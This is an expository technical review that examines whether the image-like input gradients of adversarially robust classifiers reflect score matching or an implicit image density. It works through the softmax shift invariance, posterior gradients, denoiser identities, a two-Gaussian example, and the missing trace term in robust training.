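# Score-matching and energy-based explanations of why robust classifier gradients look like images

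## Robust classifiers, input gradients and the score of a distribution

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its input gradient contains one number per pixel value, which measures how fast an output of the network would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient has the same shape as the picture, so we can display it as an image. For an ordinary classifier, this image looks like static. For a robust classifier, which is trained so that small changes to the input do not change its answer, it often shows the outlines of the photographed object, even though the training objective contains no term for this. One explanation is that robust training fits the probability distribution of the training images as a side effect, so the gradient points toward more probable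 images.

The best-known report of the effect is *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The team trained ordinary and robust networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and animal photographs from ImageNet, then plotted the input gradients, which show how the training loss changes with each pixel. The gradients of robust networks followed edges and other visible features, while those of ordinary networks had no pattern that a person could make out. The team only rescaled the gradients and clipped extreme values before plotting them, whereas earlier researchers had needed additional techniques to get anything readable from an ordinary network. They called these experiments "only exploratory".

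### Logits, losses and gradients

Write x for an image and y for a class. The network computes one raw number per class, the logit f_y(x), and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy, which is small when the correct class gets a probability near one:

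L(x, y) = −log p(y|x)

In the example the loss is 0.41 if the class with logit 2 is correct, and 2.41 if the class with logit 0 is.

For any single output g of the network, the input gradient collects the derivatives with respect to all n pixel values:

∇g(x) = (∂g/∂x₁, …, ∂g/∂xₙ)

The input gradient depends on which output g is. The logit gradient is the input gradient of one class's logit. The posterior gradient is the input gradient of log p(y|x), which is minus the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The two can differ because a change to the image can make "cat" more probable by lowering the "dog" logit without changing the "cat" logit. Published pictures of gradients do not all show the same quantity. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradient, while others have used the logit gradient.

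### Training a classifier to be robust

An ordinary classifier can be wrong about an image that differs from a correctly labelled one by an amount no person would notice. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, attacks the problem directly. For each training image it looks for the small change δ that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the loss on the changed image:

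min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

The subscript 2 means that the size of δ is its Euclidean length, or L2 norm. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues used a radius ε of 0.314, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, changes each one by about one and a half brightness levels out of 255.

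Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The method takes a step of size α up the loss, pulls the result back inside the ball of radius ε if it has left it, and repeats:

δ ← Proj( δ + α ∇L(x + δ, y) )

Mądry and colleagues mostly used a different limit, on the largest change to any one pixel, for which each step uses only the signs of the gradient. They justified trusting PGD empirically. When they started it from 100,000 random points around the same image, they found many separate maxima with nearly equal losses. Their larger CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unmodified test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, and the robust version's accuracy fell to 45.8% under their strongest attack. The inner search uses the input gradient, so adversarial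 training acts on that gradient at every step, but it never directly targets the gradient's appearance.

A gradient penalty reaches for robustness without any search. It adds the squared length of the input gradient to the loss, with a weight λ:

L(x, y) + λ ‖∇L(x, y)‖₂²

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trace the idea of penalising input gradients to a 1992 paper by Drucker and Le Cun. They also reported more readable gradients a year before Tsipras and colleagues did. In their experiment, eleven subjects looked at digits that had been altered until a network misread them, and named the most plausible labels. For handwritten digits, the subjects agreed with the network's wrong answer 16.4% of the time when the network had a gradient penalty and 2.0% of the time when it was an ordinary one. For photographs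 of house numbers, they agreed 46.3% and 40.0% of the time. The subjects also judged the penalised networks' mistakes reasonable more often, but the p-values were 0.07 and 0.08, so this result is suggestive at best.

Their adversarially trained networks had gradients only slightly more readable than those of ordinary networks, which seems to conflict with the later claim that robust classifiers' gradients look like images. But these networks may not have been very robust, because they were trained against a single-step attack, and Mądry and colleagues found that single-step training with large perturbations leaves a network vulnerable to PGD.

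### Following the gradient

One can also use the gradient to alter an image, repeatedly changing it a little in the direction that favours some class and then recomputing the gradient. Tsipras and colleagues did this with a far larger perturbation radius than in training. With an ordinary network, the altered images looked like noisy copies of the originals, but with a robust network they could often pass for members of another class.

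Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned this into a way of making pictures. From a random starting image x₀ they used PGD to lower the cross-entropy for a chosen class y, while staying within a set distance of the start:

x = argmin over ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x′, y)

The same procedure, with small changes, filled in missing regions of photographs, sharpened low-resolution images and turned rough sketches of animals into something like photographs. The robust ImageNet classifier used to generate the pictures was only 45% accurate.

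However, the researchers drew the random starting images from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of real images of the target class, so some of the typical colour and layout was there before the classifier was used. This problem doesn't affect the sketches or the altered photographs. The quality measures also give conflicting results. On the Inception Score, which is higher when a standard classifier labels the images with confidence, the ImageNet pictures scored 259, ahead of the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and where lower is better, they scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues' explanation is that images optimised to raise one classifier's output tend to fool other classifiers too, which inflates the Inception Score. The Fréchet distance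 is more relevant to the density explanation because it measures closeness to the distribution of real images.

All this might still be a quirk of adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested that with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output f over many noisy copies of the image:

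f̂(x) = average of f(x + η), with η Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

The average cannot change abruptly as x moves, so the answer provably stays the same within some L2 distance. The underlying network was trained on noisy images but not adversarial ones. Kaur and colleagues took 300 steps toward a target class, staying within an L2 distance of 40 from the original photograph, which is forty times the radius Tsipras and colleagues used for training on their ImageNet subset. The results looked like the target class, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network gave a grainy version of the original. More smoothing noise tended to produce a single coherent object, and less noise scattered features across the frame. Even the good images often lacked overall coherence. One solar dish, for example, was made of several overlapping dishes.

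This points to a cause that robust training methods share. Smoothing complicates this because Kaur and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step, and averaging alone might clean up a noisy gradient. With a single copy per step, the pictures were only a little less developed, so averaging within a step is probably not the main cause, although 300 steps with different noise also amount to some averaging. The pictures also looked better when they raised the averaged logit than when they lowered the cross-entropy. They judged this by eye, but it fits the idea that logits carry information about images that the softmax discards.

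### One name for several effects

The literature calls all of this "perceptually aligned gradients", a term that Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, credit to Kaur and colleagues. They point out that it covers three different things:

- **Highlighted object regions.** A single gradient, displayed as a picture, picks out the parts of the image that matter for the label and ignores the rest.
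- **Image generation.** Following the gradient for many steps produces recognisable features of the chosen class.
- **Sharp averaged saliency maps.** A saliency map is a display of which pixels matter to a prediction. A technique called SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and the resulting map tends to look sharper than the raw gradient of an ordinary network.

Averaged saliency maps are closely tied to randomized smoothing, since the average of the gradients is the gradient of the averaged output. The other two effects, highlighting an object and generating an image of it, are easier to separate. A gradient can outline a dog even if 300 gradient steps do not produce a picture of a dog. Srinivas and colleagues say that Kaur and colleagues use the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for image generation, and that Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually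 Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, use it for highlighted regions. This division is not exact, because Ganz and colleagues describe the property as gradients that people find meaningful but test for it by making large targeted changes to images and looking at the results, which is a test of generation.

They also say that the trait is qualitative and that no metric for it existed. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness, had already made a similar complaint that the claims about human alignment rested mostly on visualisations and that nobody had tested them formally. An "image-like gradient" is therefore one in which people, in much of this literature the researchers themselves, recognise object structure.

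Engineers already use robust gradients without waiting for an explanation of why they look like images. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) steers image generation with an adversarially trained classifier because robust gradients produce convincing changes. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks for a similar reason. Its method shows how an image would have to change for a classifier to label it differently.

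### Density, score and energy

The proposed explanation needs a few ideas from probability. A density p(x) gives how much probability lies near the point x, per unit of volume:

p(x) ≥ 0, with ∫ p(x) dx = 1

For CIFAR-10, x is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Nearly all points in that space look like random noise, and a good density would put its probability in the thin regions that contain photographs.

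The score is the gradient of the log density with respect to the input:

s(x) = ∇ log p(x)

The score at each point is an arrow in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. For example, the standard normal distribution has log p(x) = −x²/2 plus a constant, so its score is −x. The score is −2 at x = 2 and +0.5 at x = −0.5, so it points toward the centre from both sides and is larger farther away. At the centre it is zero. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) compares the score to a restoring force that drives particles back to where the density is high. For images, the score at a slightly corrupted photograph should point roughly toward a cleaner one.

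The word "score" has other meanings in related work. In classical statistics it means the derivative with respect to a model's parameters, and *Tutorial on Diffusion Models for Imaging and Vision* (2024) warns against confusing that with the score discussed here. When Santurkar and colleagues write of maximising a "class score", they mean an output of the classifier.

Energy is another way of writing a density. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, define it through

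p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

so that low energy means high probability. For the standard normal, E(x) = x²/2 and Z = √(2π). For images, Z is an integral over every possible picture and nobody can compute it. The score doesn't need it. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out, Z is a constant, its gradient is zero, and so s(x) = −∇E(x). A network could therefore have the right score while nobody knows the probability of any single image.

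The score also gives a recipe for making new samples, Langevin dynamics, which repeats small steps along the score with fresh Gaussian noise ξ added each time:

x ← x + η s(x) + √(2η) ξ

This looks much like what Santurkar and colleagues did when they generated images by following the gradient of a robust classifier. But they added no noise along the way, so they needed random starting points to get variety. They were also increasing the probability of a label given an image, not the density of images. The usual way to connect these two quantities is to treat each logit as an unnormalised log density.

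Srinivas and colleagues compared robust gradients with scores from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns scores by removing noise. The two look alike, while the gradients of ordinary networks look different from both. The density explanation starts from this likeness, but it leaves some things unexplained. In a photograph of a dog, the density of the whole image covers the grass and the sky as well as the dog, so it is not obvious why a gradient that strictly followed it would single out the dog.

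The first question is whether the input gradients of robust classifiers track the density of images, and whether robust training makes them do so. If they do, the second question is what we can infer about what the network has learned. Photographs mostly show things that people have names for, so a network that had learned only the statistics of photographs might produce much the same gradients as one that had learned something like human concepts.

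## What a softmax classifier's gradient says about image density

A classifier could predict every label probability correctly without containing any information about which images are common. The density explanation therefore requires a way to derive an image density from a classifier.

### Reading the logits as log densities

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, define a joint density over images and labels directly from the logits:

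p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Here Z is a single constant, the sum over classes of the integral of exp(f_y(x)) over all images. Adding up the classes gives a density for images alone, the classifier's implicit density:

p(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) / Z

The matching energy is E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)), so an image has low energy if at least one of its logits is large. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label:

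p(y|x) = p(x, y) / p(x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

Z cancels, and what remains is the ordinary softmax, so the new reading leaves every prediction as it was. To get the density within one class, divide p(x, y) by p(y), the overall share of that class. This share doesn't depend on x, so it disappears from the gradient along with Z:

log p(x|y) = f_y(x) − log Z − log p(y)

∇ log p(x|y) = ∇f_y(x)

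The logit gradient is the score of the implicit density of class y. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, base the density explanation on this identity, proposing that input gradients have visible structure when the implicit p(x|y) is close to the real distribution of images in class y. The identity is not evidence that the two are close, because it also holds for an untrained network.

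### Adding the same function to every logit

Suppose one image has logits 2, 1 and 0, and another has 5, 4 and 3. The softmax gives both the same probabilities, but their energies are −2.41 and −5.41, so the implicit density is about twenty times higher at the second image.

In general, take any function g(x) and add it to every logit. The softmax becomes

exp(f_y(x) + g(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x) + g(x)) = exp(g(x)) exp(f_y(x)) / [ exp(g(x)) Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) ] = p(y|x)

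Every prediction and every value of the cross-entropy stay the same, while each logit gradient changes from ∇f_y(x) to ∇f_y(x) + ∇g(x). This is the shift invariance of the softmax. Since g is arbitrary, one can pick it to produce any implicit density q(x) at all:

g(x) = log q(x) − log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

The same cat-and-dog classifier is therefore compatible with either a density concentrated on photographs or one concentrated on static. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logit gradients are meaningless on their own and may not show how the classifier tells classes apart.

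*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. When the network was altered to add the same quantity to every logit, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, while heatmaps computed from the softmax outputs did not change. These heatmaps are computed at the network's last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels, but the added quantity cancels in the softmax in the same way.

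Even when no one adds such a shift on purpose, the loss doesn't ensure that normal training settles on a sensible one. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to logit k is p(k|x), minus one if k is the correct class, and these derivatives sum to zero over all classes. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore doesn't change the loss, and *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training puts no pressure on a network to relate this common shift to the image's content.

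Adversarial training and the gradient penalty both work through the cross-entropy, so their objectives also don't change when every logit shifts by g(x). If the logit gradients of a robust network do match the score of real images, something besides the loss must have tied the shift to the images. The architecture is one candidate, because the logits share nearly all their layers and a change that separates two classes will usually move the other logits too. Kaur and colleagues got better pictures from logits, which also suggests that the shift is not arbitrary in practice. Grathwohl and colleagues treat the shift as a spare degree of freedom and add a training objective that uses it to model p(x).

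### The posterior gradient

The posterior gradient doesn't have this ambiguity. Start from the logarithm of the softmax:

log p(y|x) = f_y(x) − log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

By the chain rule, the gradient of the log-sum is Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) ∇f_k(x) divided by Σ_k exp(f_k(x)), which is an average of the logit gradients weighted by the predicted probabilities. So

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇f_y(x) − Σ_k p(k|x) ∇f_k(x)

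If we add g(x) to every logit, ∇f_y(x) increases by ∇g(x). The average also increases by ∇g(x), because the probabilities sum to one, so the two changes cancel.

In terms of densities, the weighted average is the score of the implicit p(x), and the formula becomes

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − ∇ log p(x)

So the posterior gradient points toward images that are more typical of class y relative to images overall, and a step in that direction can easily lower p(x). The loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues plotted for robust networks are differences between two scores, with the sign reversed. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) considers the gradients of log p(y|x), log p(x, y) and log p(x) separately for an adversarially trained ImageNet network. Its plots keep only the 10% of pixel positions with the largest derivatives, to bring out shapes,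 so they are weak evidence about the gradient as a whole.

The subtraction helps with the puzzle of the dog on the grass. Suppose the background has the same distribution in every class and is independent of the animal. Then log p(x|y) is the sum of an animal term and a background term, and the background term drops out of the posterior gradient because it is the same for every class. Srinivas and colleagues state a similar theorem for the Bayes-optimal classifier, which outputs the true probability of each label. They divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which doesn't, and argue that this classifier's gradient is zero on the distractor. They hypothesise that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they stay within the signal.

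However, a background can be unrelated to the label and still help a classifier predict it. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt et al., 2017) gives an example in which one input value is the quantity of interest plus a disturbance and the other is the disturbance alone. The disturbance alone is useless for prediction, but the best linear model subtracts it, with weights 1 and −1, so the gradient is equally large on both inputs. Something similar could happen in photographs if the brightness of the grass helps a classifier correct for the lighting on the animal. Srinivas and colleagues' definition of a distractor requires only that it have the same distribution in every class, which the disturbance does. For a distractor to cancel out of the gradient, it must also be independent of the signal within each class.

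The posterior gradient also becomes very small when the classifier is confident. With two classes, it equals the difference between the two logit gradients multiplied by the probability of the other class, so at 99.9% confidence it is a thousandth of that difference. Srinivas and Fleuret note that noise from the training process can then easily dominate. Researchers rescale gradients before displaying them, so some of the static in published pictures could be this noise, magnified.

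### Accurate probabilities, inaccurate gradients

Exact label probabilities determine the posterior gradient, but a classifier with nearly exact probabilities can still get the gradient badly wrong, because a small error can vary steeply with the input. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) give an example in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*. In a problem with 50 input dimensions and two classes, they multiplied the true probability of one class by 1 + sin(n x₁)/n wherever that probability was below 0.7. As n grows, the ripple gets lower but no less steep, since the derivative of sin(n x₁)/n is cos(n x₁). Between n = 10 and n = 1,000, the excess of the cross-entropy over its minimum fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.343. With a taller ripple, of height 1/√n, the excess cross-entropy still fell about tenfold,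 but the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300.

An ordinary classifier can therefore have a near-optimal training loss and gradients that are mostly noise. Smoothness can limit the error in these gradients, for reasons unrelated to modelling p(x). Sahu and colleagues prove that if the classifier is about as smooth as the true label probabilities on noisy images, an excess cross-entropy of ε² limits the mean squared gradient error to the order of dε, where d is the number of input values. For images, d is in the thousands, so the guarantee is weak unless ε is tiny. They also acknowledge that some of their smoothness conditions may fail for typical deep networks.

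Robust classifiers do seem to have gradients that vary more smoothly with the image. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) adds increasing amounts of noise to face photographs and measures how much a classifier's gradient changes from one step to the next, relative to the change in the image. The robust classifier's gradient changed little, while the non-robust classifier's changed a lot. The paper takes this to mean that the non-robust gradients are uninformative. Their instability is a good reason to distrust them, but the robust gradient's stability doesn't show that it is correct, since a gradient that was the same for every image would also be perfectly stable.

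### The gradient as a difference between two denoisers

The posterior gradient has a more concrete meaning on noisy images. Let x̃ = x + σε be a photograph x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each pixel. The denoiser with the lowest mean squared error returns D(x̃), the average of all clean images that could have produced x̃, weighted by how probable each one is given x̃.

The density of noisy images is the clean density blurred by a Gaussian:

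p_σ(x̃) = ∫ p(x) N(x̃; x, σ²I) dx

Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to x̃ multiplies it by (x − x̃)/σ². Dividing by p_σ(x̃), to get the gradient of the logarithm, then turns the integral into the average of (x − x̃)/σ² over the possible clean images:

∇ log p_σ(x̃) = (D(x̃) − x̃) / σ²

This is the Tweedie–Miyasawa identity. The score of the noisy density is the correction that the best denoiser would make, divided by the noise variance. The same steps work within one class and give a denoiser D(x̃, y) that uses the label. Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, subtract one identity from the other, which removes x̃:

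∇ log p_σ(y|x̃) = (D(x̃, y) − D(x̃)) / σ²

The posterior gradient is thus the change that the label makes to the denoised image. If a photograph is so noisy that the animal in it could be a cat or a dog, the general denoiser would produce a blurry mix of the two, while the cat denoiser would produce pointed ears. The difference between their outputs should therefore contain something like a drawing of ears.

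Kaur and colleagues trained their network on noisy images. If it had learned the label probabilities perfectly, its posterior gradient would be exactly this difference, even though it was never trained to denoise. It would not need to represent p(x) either, because the difference depends only on p_σ(y|x̃). A classifier can therefore have an image-like posterior gradient even if its implicit density is badly wrong.

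With very little noise, the noisy image almost determines the clean one, so the two denoisers hardly differ. The formula divides their difference by the noise variance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this multiplies the difference by 26 when the noise is 50 brightness levels out of 255, and by about 65,000 when it is one level. Thiry and Guth point to the low-noise limit as a possible source of instability on clean images. In their terms, a robust classifier corresponds to a denoiser that mostly ignores a label conflicting with a nearly clean image. They also trained a single network to classify and denoise. At 50 levels of noise, the label evidently added little to its restoration of a CIFAR-10 image, since they had to magnify the difference between the two restorations 500 times to display it.

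### Two Gaussian classes

A small example shows what noise does to the direction of the gradient. Suppose that an image consists of two numbers, x₁ for the strength of a coarse pattern that anyone can see and x₂ for the strength of a faint detail. Two equally common classes have Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ:

μ = (1, 0.1), Σ = diag(1, 0.01)

The standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, so the class means are two standard deviations apart on both axes, and the detail is as informative as the pattern. A classifier can reach 84.1% accuracy using only one of them and 92.1% using both.

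To find the optimal gradient, subtract the two Gaussian log densities. The squared terms in x cancel because the covariances are equal, which leaves

log p(+|x) − log p(−|x) = 2 μᵀΣ⁻¹x

∇ log p(+|x) = 2 p(−|x) Σ⁻¹μ

The length of the gradient varies with x, but its direction is always Σ⁻¹μ = (1, 10). This is 84.3° from the axis of the coarse pattern, although the class means differ almost entirely along that axis. The optimal classifier is ten times as sensitive to the faint detail as to the coarse pattern because a change of 0.1 in the detail is as strong evidence as a change of 1 in the pattern.

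Adding noise of standard deviation σ to both numbers changes the covariance to Σ + σ²I and the optimal direction to (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹μ. The last column of the table shows how accurately a classifier with that gradient direction classifies clean images.

| Direction | Components | Angle from the visible axis | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, no noise | (1, 10) | 84.3° | 92.1% |
| Optimal, σ = 0.1 | (0.99, 5) | 78.8° | 91.0% |
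| Optimal, σ = 0.5 | (0.80, 0.38) | 25.7° | 85.2% |
| Optimal, σ = 1 | (0.50, 0.10) | 11.2° | 84.6% |
| Difference of class means | (1, 0.1) | 5.7° | 84.4% |

Noise with σ = 0.5 is five times the natural spread of the faint detail but only half that of the coarse pattern, so it destroys most of the evidence in the detail. The classifier also becomes more robust. Without noise, a perturbation of length 0.2 moves the average member of a class across the decision boundary, and at σ = 1 the required length is 1. In gaining this robustness, the classifier loses nearly all the accuracy that the detail had contributed.

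So an optimal classifier of clean data need not have image-like gradients. The example is also a problem for the hypothesis of Srinivas and colleagues. Both numbers carry information about the label, so there is no distractor and the gradient (1, 10) lies entirely within the signal, yet it barely shows the pattern that a person would see. However, Srinivas and colleagues define their optimal classifier on perturbed images, so the hypothesis may still hold if the perturbation is large enough. Fitting the density of clean images wouldn't produce image-like gradients either. The score of the positive class is −Σ⁻¹(x − μ), and at a typical point its component along the faint detail is about ten times larger than its component along the visible pattern.

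Adversarial training has a similar effect in this setting. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyses two Gaussian classes with means ±μ and a shared covariance, and finds that training against L2 perturbations recovers the true mean but replaces the covariance with

Σ_r = Σ/2 + aI + (aΣ + Σ²/4)^½

where a tends to grow with the size of the allowed perturbation. If a = 0.25, the gradient in our example lies 25.5° from the visible axis, almost the same as with Gaussian noise of variance 0.25. But the model in that analysis fits the Gaussians by maximum likelihood, and the adversary tries to make the image improbable, not the label. A density model is part of the set-up from the start, so the result can't show that adversarial training of an ordinary classifier produces one.

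Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, did a similar analysis with realistic images. They fitted mixtures of Gaussians to photographs of faces and to handwritten digits, then drew new images from the fitted models so that they could compute the optimal classifier exactly. When the variance in the narrowest directions was the same throughout, fooling the optimal classifier of male and female faces took an average L2 change of 3.3, which visibly altered the face. When they added a much broader component to each class, a nearly invisible change of 0.9 was enough. The cause differs from the two-Gaussian example, where both classes are equally narrow, but in both cases the data alone determine whether an optimal classifier responds to visible features.

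They also trained ordinary convolutional networks on the images for which the optimal classifier was robust. On smiling and unsmiling faces, it took an average change of 3.14 to fool the optimal classifier but only 0.86 to fool the network. Training the network on up to a million images did not significantly change this. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, took a change of 2.23 to fool on the same task. So an ordinary network's noise-like gradient may reflect faint but real evidence in the data, as in the two-Gaussian example, or the network may have failed to find a robust solution that was available.

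## How far adversarial training and gradient penalties amount to score matching

Neither adversarial training nor the gradient penalty explicitly involves a density of images, so the density explanation needs a reason why they would fit one. Srinivas and Fleuret looked for that reason in score matching, which fits a density model by making its score match the score of the data. They noted that score matching and robust training both tend to limit the size of gradients around the training images, that both produce image-like gradients, and that classifiers trained to model images as well as labels had proved more robust. They conjectured that score matching "may have similar outcomes as adversarial training" and left the proof to future work. In 2023, Srinivas and colleagues still had no rigorous account of why robust training has the effects they measured, and no proof or refutation of the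 conjecture seems to have appeared by late 2026. However, we can compare the objectives term by term.

### The two terms of score matching

Let s(x) be the score of the data and s_θ(x) the score of a model with parameters θ. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, proposed choosing θ to minimise the average squared distance between them:

J(θ) = ½ E‖s_θ(x) − s(x)‖²

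Here E is the average over the data. Nobody knows s(x) for photographs, but Hyvärinen showed that the objective doesn't need it. In one dimension, expanding the square gives ½E[s_θ²], which involves only the model, ½E[s²], which doesn't depend on θ, and a cross term −∫ p(x) s(x) s_θ(x) dx. Since s = p′/p, the cross term equals −∫ p′(x) s_θ(x) dx. Integration by parts turns this into ∫ p(x) s_θ′(x) dx, as long as p(x)s_θ(x) goes to zero far from the data. The result for any number of pixels is

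J(θ) = E[ tr ∇s_θ(x) + ½‖s_θ(x)‖² ] + constant

The matrix ∇s_θ is the Hessian of the model's log density, which contains its second derivatives. The trace of this matrix is the sum of the curvatures along every pixel axis, and it is negative where the log density curves downward, as it does at a peak.

The squared score is smallest when the model's density is completely flat, giving every possible image the same probability. The trace counteracts this because it is lowest when every training image sits on a sharp peak, so Hyvärinen describes it as a kind of normalisation.

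Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution and the model's log density is −ax²/2 plus a constant. The model's score is −ax, its derivative is −a, and the average of x² is 1, so

J(a) = −a + a²/2 + constant

This is smallest at a = 1, the correct value. Without the trace term, only a²/2 remains, which is smallest at a = 0, where the model treats all points on the line as equally probable.

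### Score matching by denoising

The trace is expensive to compute for images, and digital images cause a further problem. As Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, point out, pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the log density isn't even continuous. Adding Gaussian noise to the data solves both problems. Pascal Vincent showed in 2011 that a model learns the score of the noisy images x̃ if we train it to match the score of the noise around each clean image x, which is −(x̃ − x)/σ²:

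J_σ(θ) = ½ E‖s_θ(x̃) + (x̃ − x)/σ²‖²

This objective contains the trace in a form that needs no second derivatives. Expanding the square gives ½E‖s_θ(x̃)‖² plus E[s_θ(x̃)·(x̃ − x)]/σ² plus a constant. The second term is the average dot product of the model's score with the noise, divided by σ². For Gaussian noise, another integration by parts shows that this term equals the average trace of ∇s_θ at the noisy images. The term lowers the objective when the model's score points against the noise, back toward the clean image.

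In the one-dimensional example with σ = 0.5, the denoising objective is −a + 0.625a² plus a constant, and it has its minimum at a = 0.8. This value is correct for the noisy data, whose variance is 1.25, but not for the original data. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes this mismatch as a drawback of the method. Less noise brings the noisy density closer to the original, but the score then becomes hard to learn away from the data, where few noisy samples fall. Song and Kingma add that the variance of the training objective grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

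### Training a classifier on noisy images

Noise has a different effect on a classifier, which predicts a label rather than the clean image. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what a small amount of input noise adds to the training error. For a network with output y(x), target t and squared error, the noise adds one term with the squared gradient of the output and another with the output's second derivatives, summed over the inputs and multiplied by the error y − t.

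These second derivatives look like the trace in score matching, but they disappear. The best possible network outputs the average target for each x, so its errors average to zero and the second derivatives contribute nothing at the minimum. What is left is a smoothness penalty:

(σ²/2) E‖∇y(x)‖²

Score matching has no error factor in front of the trace, so nothing cancels it there.

Bishop also derived the result for cross-entropy. With two classes, let p be the predicted probability of one class and f the difference between the two logits. The noise then adds

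(σ²/2) E[ ‖∇p‖² / (p(1−p)) ] = (σ²/2) E[ p(1−p) ‖∇f‖² ]

The equality holds because ∇p = p(1−p)∇f. The penalty is also the average squared length of the posterior gradient, weighting the two labels by their predicted probabilities. So noise penalises the posterior gradient, but only weakly where the classifier is confident. This result assumes plenty of data, a network flexible enough to reach the optimum and noise small enough for the expansion to hold. Randomized smoothing often uses a lot of noise, so the result is only a rough guide for smoothed classifiers.

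### Expanding the adversarial loss

A similar expansion works for adversarial training. If the radius ε is small, the loss is nearly linear inside the ball around an image, and L(x + δ, y) is roughly L(x, y) + δ·∇L(x, y). The worst perturbation of length ε then points straight along the gradient, so

max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ε ‖∇L(x, y)‖₂

*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) gives a short proof that also covers other norms. For example, if the limit is on the largest change to any one pixel, the sum of the absolute derivatives replaces the Euclidean length of the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives the gradient penalty a weight of ε/2 because it averages the loss on clean and attacked images. Its experiments support the correspondence between this kind of training and a gradient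 penalty.

The gradient's length appears here without a square, whereas the usual gradient penalty and score matching both square it. This matters when gradients are already short, because a squared penalty then becomes very weak and an unsquared one doesn't. The difference is easy to remove. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) replaces the hard limit on the perturbation with a penalty h(δ), subtracted from the loss that the adversary maximizes. If h(δ) = ‖δ‖²/(4λ), then to first order the best perturbation is 2λ∇L, and the increase in loss minus the penalty is exactly λ‖∇L‖², the usual gradient penalty.

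A more serious limitation is that the expansion assumes a small ε. If the loss gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the error of the linear approximation is at most βε²/2, which may be large for a network whose gradient changes quickly. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows that, for the logistic loss, a norm penalty generally gives only an upper bound on the adversarial objective, although the bound is tight for linear classifiers. PGD takes several steps because one linear step can miss the worst perturbation. So even a proof that gradient penalties amount to score matching would not automatically apply to adversarial training as people practise it.

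### The missing trace

To first order, robust training minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. The penalty resembles the squared score in Hyvärinen's objective, but nothing in robust training corresponds to the trace term.

In the one-dimensional example, leaving out the trace gave a flat density. A robust classifier doesn't become flat in the same way, because the cross-entropy is low only if the logits of different classes differ. But the cross-entropy can't replace the trace, which makes the model respond to which images are common. The cross-entropy depends on how labels vary between images, and the labels alone don't determine the density.

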